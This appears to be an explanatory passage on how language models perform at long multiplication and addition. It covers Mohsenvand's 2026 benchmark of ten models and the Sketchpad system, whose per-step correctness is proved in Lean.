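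In the study by Balter and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. It made no errors up to a difficulty of 100, and its accuracy began to fall only at about 360, which corresponds to two ten-digit numbers with one zero each. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models. A comparison that doesn't account for how much working each model wrote therefore partly measures that amount.

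Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models in October 2026 on products of numbers with two to 20 digits and sums of numbers with ten to 1,000. Each model had one attempt at each of 220 problems and could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Only exact answers on the first attempt counted, so neither repeated sampling nor near misses can have inflated these scores. The models also cannot have memorized the long sums or the longest products.

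There were only 20 problems of each length, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as 84%. The scores also measure only what the models can do with written reasoning, which doesn't help a model that uses it poorly. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model in the comparison, got 23 problems right without written reasoning and only three with it. Five other open-weight models got between 149 and 199 right, and failed mostly because they ran out of tokens.

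As with addition, a model that runs code leaves the calculation to the program. Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, falls between code and written reasoning. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid, shows Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time and moves the view, but it computes no digit of the answer. After extra training, the model writes each digit and carry and, in multiplication, also chooses the next operation. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 takes 56 such steps.

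The network can receive only 2,446 different views across all of Sketchpad's procedures, of which 1,553 belong to multiplication. Mohsenvand used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that if the network is right on every view, each of its steps is right in a calculation of any length. The proof does not cover the program that arranges the steps. The network was right on all 2,446 views on the laptop that ran it, and Sketchpad then solved all 220 problems. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite test can give such a guarantee when each step may depend on all the earlier ones, as in ordinary written reasoning.

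Sketchpad's network got only 12 of the 2,446 views right before it was trained on all of them, and got every one right afterwards. A lookup table of that size would also get a perfect score, so the result is not evidence that the network worked out multiplication from examples. For someone who only needs correct products, memorisation is enough, because the table of steps is complete.
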